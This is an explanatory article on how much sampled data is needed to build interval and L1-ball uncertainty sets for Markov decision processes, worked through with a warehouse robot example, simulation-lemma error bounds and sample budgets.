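# How much data a learned uncertainty set needs as the state space grows

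## What a learned uncertainty set is and what its data cost means

An uncertainty set is a collection of models of one system, any of which may be the true one. Engineers use these sets to prove properties of systems whose probabilities they can only estimate. They collect data, keep every model that is plausible given the data, and check whether a safety property holds for the worst of those models. If the set contains the true model, a property that holds for the worst model also holds for the real system.

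A proof of this kind covers the real system only if the set contains it, and the result is useful only if the set is small. Both depend on data, and the amount needed can grow steeply with the number of states. Anyone planning such a proof therefore has to ask how much data it will need, including advocates of guaranteed-safe AI with their learned world models.

### The model and the running example

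The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states and A actions. Each state-action pair has its own probability distribution over next states, and earlier states and actions do not affect it.

A small warehouse robot, for example, might work on a floor of 250 cells. A state records the robot's cell, whether it carries a tote and whether its battery is low, so there are 1,000 states. The robot has 10 actions: drive in one of four directions, slowly or fast, operate the lift, or wait. A complete model of the robot therefore has 10,000 distributions, one per state-action pair, containing up to 10 million transition probabilities in total.

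A policy is a rule that picks the action. The robot starts at its dock and should bring a tote to the packing station within a horizon of H = 100 steps. A few cells form a walkway for people, and entering one triggers an emergency stop that ends the run in failure. The chance of reaching the packing station in time is a reachability probability, the probability of entering a chosen set of target states. The warehouse's owner wants to know this probability to within 0.05, at 99% confidence.

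Because of the deadline, the best action can depend on the steps left as well as on the state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) handles this by giving each period its own copy of the state set. The robot's floor, however, is the same at every step, so one table of probabilities serves all 100 steps. Much of the theory surveyed in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) lets the transitions differ from step to step, which multiplies the number of unknown distributions by H. Figures from the two conventions need converting before they can be compared.

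### Sample, infer, solve

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to analyse an MDP with unknown probabilities as a loop of sampling, inferring and solving. One state-action pair is enough to show how the loop works.

To collect samples, a technician puts the loaded robot in a cell beside the walkway and orders it to drive ahead fast, 1,280 times. It reaches the next cell 1,088 times, slips and stays put 128 times, and drifts into the walkway 64 times. The observed shares are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05.

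To infer the true probabilities, the analyst puts a margin around each observed share, usually with Hoeffding's inequality. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) states that after n trials, with a permitted chance of error δ, the true probability lies within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the observed share. Splitting a 1% chance of error evenly over the three successors gives a margin of 0.05. The intervals are then 0.80 to 0.90 for the next cell, 0.05 to 0.15 for staying put, and 0 to 0.10 for the walkway.

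Solving means finding the best and worst values that these intervals allow. Suppose the robot's chance of eventual success is 0.95 from the next cell, 0.85 from where it stands and 0 from the walkway. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for the worst case, which starts every successor at its lower bound and then assigns the remaining probability to the least valuable successors first. The lower bounds add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15. The walkway gets 0.10 and reaches its upper bound, staying put gets the other 0.05, and the next cell remains at 0.80. The worst value is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.845. Assigning the probability in the opposite order gives the best value, 0.94. The raw shares would have given 0.8925, with no indication of how wrong that might be.

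For the whole model the analyst repeats this calculation in every state and for every action, working backwards from the deadline. Write V_h(s) for the success probability that the set guarantees from state s with h steps left, and U(s,a) for the set of distributions allowed at the pair (s,a). Then

V_h(s) = max over actions a of [ min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) · V_{h−1}(s′) ]

where V is always 1 at the packing station and 0 in the walkway, and V_0 is 0 everywhere except at the station. The number that comes out at the dock is the robust value, the worst value over all models in the set. To check a policy that someone has already chosen, the analyst drops the maximum and uses the policy's own action. If the target were an accident, the worst case would be the largest probability and the minimum would become a maximum.

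If the gap between best and worst value is still too wide, the loop returns to sampling. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of trials fixed in advance, but the loop checks the data repeatedly and stops once the interval is narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier work of this type used the full error allowance again at each pass, which invalidates its proofs of correctness. They instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously, and report that their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. Whether a claimed guarantee is valid therefore depends in part on the rule used to stop collecting data.

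### Intervals, L1 balls and credal sets

The set in the example is an interval set. Each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, and the set contains every distribution that satisfies these bounds. An MDP with such bounds on every transition is an interval MDP.

An L1 ball contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the estimate, summed over all successors, stay within a single radius. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions can give to any one event. For the 1,280 trials above, Weissman's inequality, the standard one here, gives a radius of 0.10 at 99% confidence. The ball and the interval set are identical with three successors, because a shift of 0.05 in one probability must be offset by the other two, but they differ with four or more.

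Both are credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions. A set is convex if any mixture of two members is also a member. Credal sets predate their use in learning, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) credits them to Levi's work of 1980 and Walley's of 1991. Convexity matters mostly for computation. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) writes both equal-width intervals and L1 balls as lists of linear inequalities, so a linear program can find the worst member.

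### Rectangularity

The backward calculation takes a separate minimum at each state-action pair. This is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the choice of distribution at one pair does not restrict the choice at any other. The set for the whole model is then the product of the 10,000 local sets. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both this condition and a weaker one, which keeps the choices independent across states but allows constraints to link the distributions for different actions in the same state.

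Rectangularity makes the problem tractable. In the table that Suilen and colleagues compile, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time for convex rectangular sets and is NP-hard when constraints link different states. But rectangular sets can also include unrealistic models. If worn wheels make the robot drift, they make it drift everywhere, yet a rectangular set contains a model with worn wheels in one cell and new ones in the next. The robust value is still a valid bound, since extra models can only make the worst case worse, but it may be needlessly pessimistic. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) shows that using known links between transitions can yield substantially tighter estimates from the same data.

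The backward calculation allows the worst-case distribution for a pair to change each time the robot returns to it. Compared with using the same distribution at every visit, this can lower the bound over a fixed 100 steps but can never raise it, so the guarantee still holds.

### Three meanings of "tight"

People call a learned set tight when each probability interval is narrow, when the L1 radius of each distribution is small, or when the best and worst values are close together. The amount of data calculated for one of these criteria can be far too small or far too large for another, because each depends differently on the number of states.

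Interval width requires the least data. Waggoner (2014), in *ℓ_p Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions*, shows that learning every probability in a distribution to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, however many outcomes there are. In a whole model, the analyst also has to split the permitted probability of error across all the intervals. For the robot, that could mean a billionth for each, but the margin depends on that figure only through a logarithm.

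A small L1 radius takes far more data. According to Waggoner, learning a distribution over n outcomes to within an L1 distance of ε requires on the order of n/ε² samples, and that many are enough. If any state can follow any other, the samples needed per state-action pair therefore grow in proportion to S. Narrow intervals are no substitute, as an extreme case shows. Suppose the estimate gives each of 1,000 states a probability of 0.001 of coming next, with a margin of 0.05 on every entry. The intervals then admit a distribution that puts all the probability on 20 states. Its L1 distance from the estimate is 1.96, out of a maximum of 2, so the set gives almost no information about where the robot will go.

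The extra data makes the error bound general. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) explains that total variation distance controls the error in the average of every function bounded between 0 and 1. A small L1 radius therefore limits the one-step error for any property the owner might think of later.

The owner asked about the gap between the best and worst value, and neither of the other measures determines it alone. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that the value can be less precise than the transition probabilities behind it. If the robot has a 0.001 chance of drifting into the walkway at each of 100 steps, it fails in about 9.5% of runs; at 0.002 it fails in about 18%. An error of 0.001 in the transition probability therefore changes the failure probability by more than the tolerance of 0.05. The value can also be more precise than the transition probabilities, because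 some of them don't affect the property. For example, nobody needs to estimate what the robot would do after an emergency stop.

How the value gap scales with S therefore depends on the property, the horizon and the method. Controlling the value gap may take less data than controlling the L1 radius as S grows. The amount of data that Steier reports for learning a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to S, whereas achieving a fixed L1 radius at every state-action pair takes a total that grows with S². This comparison is only suggestive, because finding a good policy is a different task from certifying one.

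### What the guarantee promises

Under a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, the result is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For the robot, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, so if the owner repeated the whole sampling campaign many times, at most one campaign in a hundred would give an answer more than 0.05 from the truth. This 99% probability is separate from the robot's success rate, which could be certified as 0.6.

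A valid bound can be too wide to be useful. Meggendorfer and colleagues give the example of a die thrown five times without showing a one. At 90% confidence, the chance of a one lies between 0 and 0.55. Schnitzer and colleagues assign the interval from 0 to 1 to any pair without data, and the robust value is still a correct lower bound. With a sound method, the answer is valid however little data there is, and more data make it narrower.

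The 99% confidence holds only if the assumptions behind it do. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, note that Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. If the warehouse owner resurfaces the floor after the trials, the 99% applies only to the old floor.

### How the data arrive, and what the analyst already knows

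The same number of samples can be easy or hopeless to obtain, depending on access. Kueffner and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

- With simulator access the analyst can draw a next state from any chosen state-action pair. For the robot this means putting it in any cell, with any load and battery level, and trying any action.
- With trajectories and reset, every run starts at the dock. The analyst chooses the actions but has to steer the robot to the state of interest, and some states may be hard to reach.
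- A fixed batch is last year's logs. If they contain no low-battery runs in the far aisle, no method of analysis will supply them.

The bounds also use different units. Bounds for simulator access usually count single transitions, while bounds for trajectories often count whole runs, each of which has up to 100 transitions here.

In a grey-box setting, the analyst knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. For example, the floor plan shows that driving ahead can end in three places. In a black-box setting, any of the 1,000 states might follow. A transition too rare to appear in the data might still exist, and without a deadline, even a tiny chance per step can eventually decide the outcome. Kueffner and colleagues therefore conclude that guarantees for reachability without a deadline are in general impossible in a black box, unless the analyst can assume a lower bound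 on the non-zero transition probabilities. A horizon of 100 steps limits the problem, because an overlooked transition of probability q can change the result by at most 100q.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Results on how much data is needed are either upper bounds or minimax lower bounds. An upper bound is a number of samples with which a particular method succeeds on every model in the class. It may be loose, and a better method may need fewer samples. A minimax lower bound is a number of samples below which every possible method fails on at least one model in the class. The warehouse may not be such a model, so a lower bound doesn't prove that its robot needs that many samples. It does prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer samples for every robot of the same size.

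Both kinds of result often leave out constants and logarithms, which is acceptable in a theorem but can make an estimate of how much data to collect badly wrong. When the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant, as in Waggoner's result for L1 learning, a better statistical method can reduce the data needed in the worst case by little more than that constant factor. Larger reductions require stronger assumptions about the system or a narrower question about it.

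## Setting the transition accuracy that a long horizon requires

The warehouse owner's tolerance of 0.05 applies to the robot's chance of reaching the packing station in time. Samples, however, reduce the uncertainty about individual transition distributions, and small errors in these estimates can build up over 100 steps. The analyst therefore has to work out how accurate the estimates must be before calculating how many samples are needed.

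### How errors add up before a deadline

Two copies of the robot start at the dock and follow the same policy. One moves according to the true probabilities and the other according to the estimated ones, and at every state-action pair the two distributions differ by at most e in total variation distance. The analyst can then use a coupling, which draws both next states from a shared source of randomness, to make the copies move identically with probability at least 1 − e.

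After H steps the copies are still together with probability at least (1 − e)^H. The outcome can differ between them only if they have separated, so the two models' probabilities of reaching the packing station in time differ by at most

1 − (1 − e)^H ≤ He

The same bound applies to any other event along the path. Lobel and Parr (2024) derive the same expression in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* by tracking how much two state distributions still overlap after a given number of steps.

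With 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.05, e can be at most 0.0005, which means an L1 radius of at most 0.001 at every state-action pair. The exact expression allows a radius of 0.00103, which takes about 5% fewer samples. The 1,280 trials of driving ahead fast gave a radius of 0.10. With that radius everywhere, the error bound would be 0.994, making the estimate nearly worthless. Since the radius shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, reducing it from 0.10 to 0.001 takes 10,000 times as many trials.

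Some models come very close to this bound. If the real robot never drifts into the walkway but the estimate gives it a 0.0005 chance per step, the true chance of an emergency stop is 0 and the estimated chance is 4.9%. An analyst who knows only the transitions' L1 radius can't count on a smaller error.

For an interval set, the required width depends on how many successors each pair has. With three successors, the margin on each probability must be 0.0005. If any of 1,000 states could come next, each margin would have to be 0.000001, because small errors on all of them could add up.

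The radius of 0.001 keeps the value calculated from the estimate within 0.05 of the truth. The robust value can be another 0.05 lower, because the worst model in the set may lie on the opposite side of the estimate from the true model. An owner who wants this certified value to be within 0.05 of the truth therefore needs a radius of 0.0005. Choosing a policy adds a further loss, since Lobel and Parr show that the policy that looks best in the estimated model can fall short of the best policy by twice the evaluation error, which is 0.10 here.

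### The simulation lemma for discounted rewards

Much of the literature replaces the deadline with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then acts as an effective horizon, and a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. Kearns and Singh proved the standard error bound for this setting, the simulation lemma, in 2002. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state it for an L1 error of at most r at every state-action pair. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the analyst knows them exactly, the value of any policy differs between the two models by at most

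γr / (2(1 − γ)²)

The original lemma limited the error in each single probability. According to Lobel and Parr, the L1 form followed in 2003.

The error bound contains the square of the effective horizon because the total reward also grows with the horizon, up to 1/(1 − γ). Dividing the bound by that maximum gives x = γr/(2(1 − γ)), which has only one factor of the effective horizon. A reachability probability can't exceed 1 however long the run, so its error bound also has only one factor. For a reward received at each of H steps, the corresponding bound is rH(H − 1)/4. An analyst who used this formula for the robot's success probability would ask for a radius of 0.00002, fifty times smaller than necessary.

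The old lemma's bound is too loose to be useful for coarse models. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a radius r of 0.10, x is 4.95, so the bound allows an error almost five times the largest value that any policy could have. This happens because the proof works backwards one step at a time and allows another r/2 of the probability to be misplaced at each step. After enough steps, the total exceeds 1.

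Lobel and Parr avoid this by counting only the probability on which the two models still agree. Their bound for known rewards is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − r/2))

which, as a share of the maximum value, equals x/(1 + x). In the example it gives 0.83 instead of 4.95, and it never exceeds 1. They also construct a pair of two-state models that differ by exactly this amount, so no further improvement is possible without more information about the system.

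The gain for certification is modest because x/(1 + x) is almost the same as x when x is small, where the old lemma is the best linear approximation to the new one. To keep the error within 5% of the maximum value, the tight bound allows a radius about 5% larger than the old bound does, which reduces the number of samples needed by roughly a tenth.

### Rare exits and open-ended guarantees

Some safety properties have no deadline. If the owner asks whether the robot will ever enter the walkway, there is no H to put into the formula.

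If a state leads back to itself with probability 0.9998, to the goal with probability 0.0001 and to failure with probability 0.0001, the chance of eventually reaching the goal is 0.5. Moving 0.00005 from the failure exit to the goal exit raises that chance to 0.75, although the total variation distance between the two models is a tenth of what the 100-step rule allows. The process stays in this state for 5,000 steps on average, so the increase is 5,000 × 0.00005 = 0.25. With a deadline of 100 steps, the same shift would change the chance by only about 0.005, because the process would rarely have left the state by then.

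If g and f are the probabilities of the goal exit and the failure exit, the chance of eventually reaching the goal is g/(g + f). This chance depends only on the ratio of g to f, not on the probability of looping, so the analyst needs to limit the relative error in each exit probability. Errors of 10% in opposite directions move the result from 0.5 to 0.55, so the tolerance of 0.05 requires a relative error of at most 10%, or 0.00001 in absolute terms.

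Hoeffding's inequality works poorly here because its margin does not depend on how rare the event is. After a million trials in this state, with a 1% chance of error split between the two exits, the margin is 0.0017. Both intervals then start at 0. The uncertainty set therefore contains models in which the process can exit only to the goal and models in which it can exit only to failure, so the bounds on the result are 0 and 1. Reaching a margin of 0.00001 would take about 30 billion trials.

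A multiplicative Chernoff bound, whose margin scales with the probability, reduces this to about 18 million. Estimating a probability q to within a relative error β takes a number of trials proportional to 1/(β²q), so an exit that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. If only this one ratio matters, the analyst can ignore the loops and count only exits. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,060 observed exits are enough to estimate the ratio to within 0.05 at 99% confidence, and collecting them takes about 5.3 million steps.

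### Relative error in larger models

An exact formula extends this reasoning to many states. *Perturbed Markov Chains* (Solan and Vieille, 2018) takes it from earlier work by Freidlin and Wentzell. The formula applies to Markov chains, and an MDP becomes a Markov chain once a policy fixes the actions. A valid selection contains one outgoing transition from each non-final state, chosen so that following them from any state leads to a final state. Its weight is the product of its transition probabilities. The probability of ending in a particular final state is the total weight of the valid selections that lead there from the starting state, divided by the total weight of all valid selections.

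If the process must end in either success or failure, the odds of success are therefore a ratio of two sums of terms that are each a product of n probabilities, where n is the number of non-final states. Suppose the estimated and true models have the same possible transitions, and each estimated probability is within a factor of 1 + β of the true one. Each product is then within a factor of (1 + β)^n of its true value, and the odds are within a factor of (1 + β)^(2n). In the two-exit example, the shift multiplied the probability of the goal exit by 1.5 and halved that of the failure exit, which tripled the odds from 1:1 to 3:1.

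This bound depends on the number of states but not on the time until exit, so it holds however slow the process is. For about 1,000 states and a tolerance of 0.05, β has to be around 0.0001. If the robot slips with probability 0.10, the analyst would need to know that probability to within 0.00001, compared with 0.0005 under the 100-step deadline. This accuracy is enough for every chain of that size with the same possible transitions, and many chains need far less.

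Solan and Vieille use a weaker condition that allows large errors on transitions the process rarely uses. They prove that small relative errors on the frequent transitions are enough to keep the exit probabilities and the long-run share of time in each state close to their true values. But the theorem's constants make it unusable for deciding how much data to collect. It requires a relative error below 1/2^S, and its error bounds contain a factor that is 27 for three states and more than 130 billion for ten.

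### Transitions that may not exist

Relative error has no meaning if a transition has probability 0 in one model and a positive probability in the other. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, illustrate this with a coin that lands on tails with a tiny probability ε. Someone tosses it until tails comes up. The probability of ever seeing tails is 0 if ε is 0 but 1 if ε is positive, however small, so it is discontinuous at ε = 0.

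More data cannot remove this jump. A million tosses without tails show, at 99% confidence, that ε is below about 0.000005, but an uncertainty set with that upper limit still contains both 0 and positive values, so the bounds on eventual success remain 0 and 1. With a deadline of 100 steps, the chance of tails before the deadline would be at most about 0.0005.

Fatmi and colleagues also identify a risk in shrinking a model before analysing it. Verification tools often merge states that behave identically, and in the coin example a state with ε = 0 behaves identically to one the system can never leave. If the true ε is slightly positive, the merged model mispredicts what eventually happens. The researchers give a polynomial-time test that finds pairs of states that remain similar under any small change in the probabilities.

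An open-ended guarantee therefore needs an assumption from outside the data. In a grey box, that assumption is the list of possible transitions, which lets the analyst exclude models that drop an existing transition or add a new one. Rare transitions still need accurate estimates, as the two-exit example shows, and their probability intervals must stay above 0.

If the system is a black box, the analyst has to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If no possible transition in the warehouse has a probability below 0.001, each state-action pair has at most 1,000 successors and the whole model has at most 10 million transitions. About 20,700 trials of each pair are then enough to observe every possible transition at least once, with 99% confidence, and the analyst can treat any transition not observed as impossible. The minimum also limits how rare an exit can be, and therefore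 how many trials are needed to estimate its probability to a given relative error. The trials can't confirm the minimum, so it has to come from knowledge of the warehouse floor and the machine.

### Finding the transitions that need accuracy

All these rules are based on the worst chain of a given size or horizon. In a particular chain, most transitions may hardly affect the result. Su and Rosenblum (2013), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, use a condition number κ to measure how sensitive the result is to each distribution. If the distribution changes by a small L1 distance Δ, the reachability probability changes by at most about κΔ. Their formula for κ amounts to half the expected number of visits to the state, multiplied by the difference in value between its best and worst successors. A distribution therefore needs to be estimated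 accurately if the process visits its state often and the successors differ widely in value.

For the two-exit state, the condition number κ is ½ × 5,000 × 1 = 2,500. In two of Su and Rosenblum's test cases, it is 0.31 for a frog hopping between four rocks and 0.008 for a protocol by which computers choose network addresses. The same L1 error thus has more than 300,000 times as much effect in the two-exit example as in the protocol.

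A condition number gives a linear approximation, so it cannot guarantee a bound on the error. In the protocol, a change of 0.006 in L1 distance moved the result by 0.000048, slightly more than the predicted 0.000047. *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008) shows that, for a fixed number of steps, working backwards through credal sets gives the exact highest and lowest expected values, with computation that grows linearly in the number of steps. Condition numbers are useful earlier, for deciding where to sample next.

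Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, apply this idea to interval models. They calculate how the robust bound changes with one more sample, rather than how the result changes with a probability. In their introductory example, a vehicle delivers a package across five types of terrain and may slip on each. The initial samples give an expected travel time of 25.51 steps, while the true figure is 21.62.

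| Terrain | Samples so far | Change in estimated travel time per unit of slip probability | Change in upper bound per extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Travel time is most sensitive to slipping on terrain 4, but the analyst already has 60 samples there. One more sample on terrain 1 reduces the upper bound about 40 times as much as one more on terrain 4. Terrain 3 needs no more samples because the vehicle's route never crosses it.

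Calculating the derivatives adds little to the time it takes to solve a robust model. For a model with 20,000 states and 1,000 unknown slip probabilities, Badings and colleagues needed 340 seconds to find the robust value and another 3.5 seconds to find the most influential parameter. With 80,000 states, the robust calculation exceeded their one-hour limit. They handled 1.28 million states with 1,000 parameters, but only in ordinary models, which use point estimates instead of intervals.

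They also tested whether derivatives save samples, using a grid world with 800 states and 100 terrain types and a drone model with 4,179 states and 1,053 parameters. They started with 100 samples per parameter, then repeatedly chose one parameter to sample further. Choosing the parameter with the highest derivative brought the bound towards the true value faster than sampling evenly, choosing the widest interval, or choosing by interval width weighted by expected visits.

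These tests make a good case for targeted sampling, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters could sample any parameter at will, and many states shared the same slip probability. The method also assumes that no transition's probability can fall to zero, which rules out the discontinuity. Each interval had 90% confidence for its own parameter only, so a real certificate would need to divide the allowed error among the parameters and use confidence sequences.

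The ranking also applies to one policy. Luo and colleagues give a second version of the simulation lemma for models that are accurate on average over the states in the collected data. Its bound adds a term for how far the evaluated policy departs from the one that collected the data. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that this departure matters because a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which an optimised policy may then use repeatedly. They show that searching for the policy on which the model errs most is a reinforcement learning problem whose reward at each step measures the model's one-step error. In their experiments, collecting data where this search led reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered for control by a factor of 1.5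 to 2.2.

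## Computing the data needed for a full table of transitions

An L1 radius of 0.001 at every state-action pair keeps the robot's estimated chance of success within 0.05 of the truth. The most direct approach is to sample all 10,000 pairs until every estimated distribution is that accurate. The number of samples this takes is the baseline for judging any method meant to need fewer.

### From a radius to a sample size

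The calculation takes four steps:

1. Choose the L1 radius r. For a deadline of H steps and a tolerance of ε, r = 2ε/H.
2. Divide the permitted chance of error δ evenly over the SA pairs, which leaves δ/(SA) for each.
3. Calculate the number of samples n for one pair from the number k of its possible successors.
4. Multiply n by SA.

The formula for the third step is Weissman's inequality solved for n:

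n = 2[ln(2^k − 2) + ln(SA/δ)] / r²

The formula follows from applying Hoeffding's inequality to groups of successors. The excess of a group, such as "the next cell or the walkway", is the share of trials that ended in it minus its true probability. The L1 distance is twice the largest excess of any group. For one group, the chance of an excess of r/2 or more is at most exp(−nr²/2). There are 2^k groups, but the empty group and the group of all successors always have zero excess, so 2^k − 2 remain. Adding the bounds for these groups and setting the sum equal to δ/(SA) gives the formula.

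For large k, ln(2^k − 2) is about 0.69k, so the samples per pair grow in proportion to the number of successors. If any state can follow any other, k equals S, and multiplying by SA pairs gives a total proportional to S²A. Jamieson derives the same growth in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* and attributes it to uniformity, meaning that the data make the estimated value accurate for every policy at once.

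Jamieson's result leaves out constants and contains the product S · ln(SA/δ), which is about 13,800 for the robot. The bracket in Weissman's formula contains a sum, which equals 707. An analyst who replaced that sum with the product would ask for about 20 times too many samples.

### The robot's budget

If any of the 1,000 states can follow any other, the two terms in the bracket are 693.1 and 13.8. Each pair then needs about 1.4 billion samples, and the whole model needs 14 trillion. A robot making one move per second would take about 450,000 years to collect that many. Software simulating a million moves per second would take 164 days, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulated warehouse.

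A real robot can't jump from one end of the floor to the other. If the analyst knows that each pair has at most five possible successors, the bracket falls to 17.2, the samples per pair to 34 million and the total to about 340 billion. That is 41 times less data, but still almost 11,000 years of driving. If no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, finding the successors first takes 20,700 trials per pair, which is less than 0.1% of the 34 million.

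The radius of 0.0005 needed to certify the worst-case value to within 0.05 quadruples these totals. Doubling the number of steps also quadruples them.

Higher confidence requires comparatively little extra data. Reducing the permitted probability of error from one in a hundred to one in a billion adds 2% to the larger budget and nearly doubles the smaller one. Doubling the number of states nearly quadruples the budget when every state can follow every other, because both the number of state-action pairs and the number of successors double. The number of states matters much less when each action leads to only a few of them. With five successors per pair, doubling the number of states raises the budget by a factor of only 2.1.

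### How much a sharper inequality could save

Weissman's inequality is close to the best possible for observed shares. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, calculate the average L1 error when all k outcomes are equally likely. With many samples it is about 0.8√(k/n). For 1,000 outcomes, bringing this average down to 0.001 takes 640 million samples, a little under half of the 1.4 billion. In the worst case, no sharper inequality for the same estimate can reduce the number of samples needed below 640 million.

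Qian and colleagues made this calculation to test a published inequality by Agrawal and Jia (2017) that doesn't include the number of outcomes. If it were correct, 28 million samples per pair would be enough for the robot, regardless of the number of successors. The case of equally likely outcomes is a counterexample. An older inequality by Devroye applies only when the permitted error is below 3·exp(−4k/5), so the confidence level it requires depends on the number of outcomes, k. A sample budget for dense transitions that doesn't grow with S is therefore suspect.

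*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) improves on Weissman's inequality when there are many outcomes. It replaces the factor 2^k with roughly (3.2n/k)^(k/2), which is smaller only when n is below about 1.25k. The robot's budget has more than a million samples per outcome, so the improvement doesn't help.

Nearly deterministic actions need fewer samples. The full form of Weissman's inequality, which *Privacy with Estimation Guarantees* (2017) reproduces, has an exponent that grows when one outcome dominates. If the robot ends up where the command sends it at least 99% of the time, the number of samples falls by 57%, but the analyst has to know that the action is this reliable before collecting the data.

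### Why narrow intervals are not enough

Many verification tools learn an interval for each transition probability instead of an L1 ball. With 10 million transitions, if each interval is allowed an error probability of one in a billion, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.01 after about 107,000 samples per pair. The total is 1.1 billion samples, which looks small next to 14 trillion. With ten times as many states, the samples per pair rise by only 22%.

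The permitted error should be divided among the transitions. In their paper on anytime learning, Suilen and colleagues print a formula that divides the margin instead. This must be a slip, since the intervals would then narrow as the model grew, without any extra data.

When 1,000 states can follow, however, a margin of 0.01 is ten times the typical probability, so the intervals barely constrain the distribution, as with the margin of 0.05 in the earlier example. They bound the L1 distance from the estimate only by the sum of the margins, which is 10 here, although that distance can never exceed 2.

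With the margin of 0.000001 needed for an L1 radius of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality gives 10.7 trillion samples per pair. Intervals that are narrower for rare transitions need fewer samples. Their margins shrink with the square root of the probability, and the square roots of k probabilities add up to at most √k, so the number of samples grows with k instead of k². The robot would still need about 43 billion samples per pair, 30 times as many as with an L1 ball, because the logarithm now multiplies the number of successors instead of being added to it.

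The following table gives the cost of an L1 radius of 0.001 for all 10,000 pairs at 99% confidence.

| Possible successors of each pair | Samples per pair, L1 ball | Whole model, L1 ball | Whole model, Hoeffding intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 million | 310 billion | 310 billion |
| 5 | 34 million | 340 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| 50 | 97 million | 970 billion | 230 trillion |
| 1,000 | 1.4 billion | 14 trillion | 107,000 trillion |

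With 50 successors, the choice between an L1 ball and intervals already matters more than the number of successors does.

### Reaching the states

All these totals assume access to a simulator. Runs from the dock provide the same kind of data, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suilen and colleagues therefore cut each run into single transitions and treat the visits to a state-action pair as independent trials, though getting enough visits is difficult.

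Suppose that even the best policy for reaching a certain low-battery state gets there only once in 10,000 runs. With five successors per pair, the state's ten actions need 344 million visits in total, or 3.4 trillion runs. At up to 100 steps each, those runs could contain a thousand times as many transitions as the simulator budget for the entire model. The data would be of little use to the warehouse's owner, because treating every visit to that state as a failure would lower the guaranteed success probability by at most 0.0001. An analyst can therefore leave out a few such states but has to add up their probabilities, because a thousand of them could use up the whole tolerance.

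Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a learner may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the state space. Their bound for a learning algorithm is of order S²A and resembles the budget above, but it limits the number of steps on which the algorithm's policy is clearly worse than the best one. Those steps may come at any time, so the bound doesn't limit how long it takes to complete the table of transitions.

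If a state-action pair never occurs in a fixed batch of data, its uncertainty set contains every possible distribution over its successor states. In the worst case, the robot always moves from that pair to the worst successor. This does no harm if a good policy can avoid the pair, but a policy that depends on it loses most of its guarantee.

A pair with only a few visits is as unconstrained as one with none. If any of 1,000 states can follow, Weissman's radius stays at 2 or more, and so excludes nothing, until a pair has 354 visits. With five possible successors, nine visits bring the radius below 2, but a useful radius takes far more. In that case, a log of 100 million transitions spread evenly over the 10,000 pairs gives a radius of 0.059, and the error bound over 100 steps is 0.95. Real logs are also uneven, and the number of visits to each pair is random, so the analyst needs confidence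 sequences or another method that accounts for random visit counts.

### Experiments with learned intervals

Researchers in statistical model checking, who verify systems by sampling them, faced much larger numbers for properties without a deadline. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022) describe what they call the naïve solution for long-run average reward. The analyst estimates every transition probability to a preset accuracy, solves the learned model, and uses a general theorem to bound how far the estimation errors can shift the result. The required number of samples is astronomical even for Markov chains with a handful of states. They object that the procedure puts as much effort into irrelevant transitions as into important ones, does not exploit estimates that are more accurate than required, and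 gives no answer if stopped early.

The robot's budget has the same weaknesses because it also sets the same accuracy for every pair in advance. Its deadline keeps the total in the trillions.

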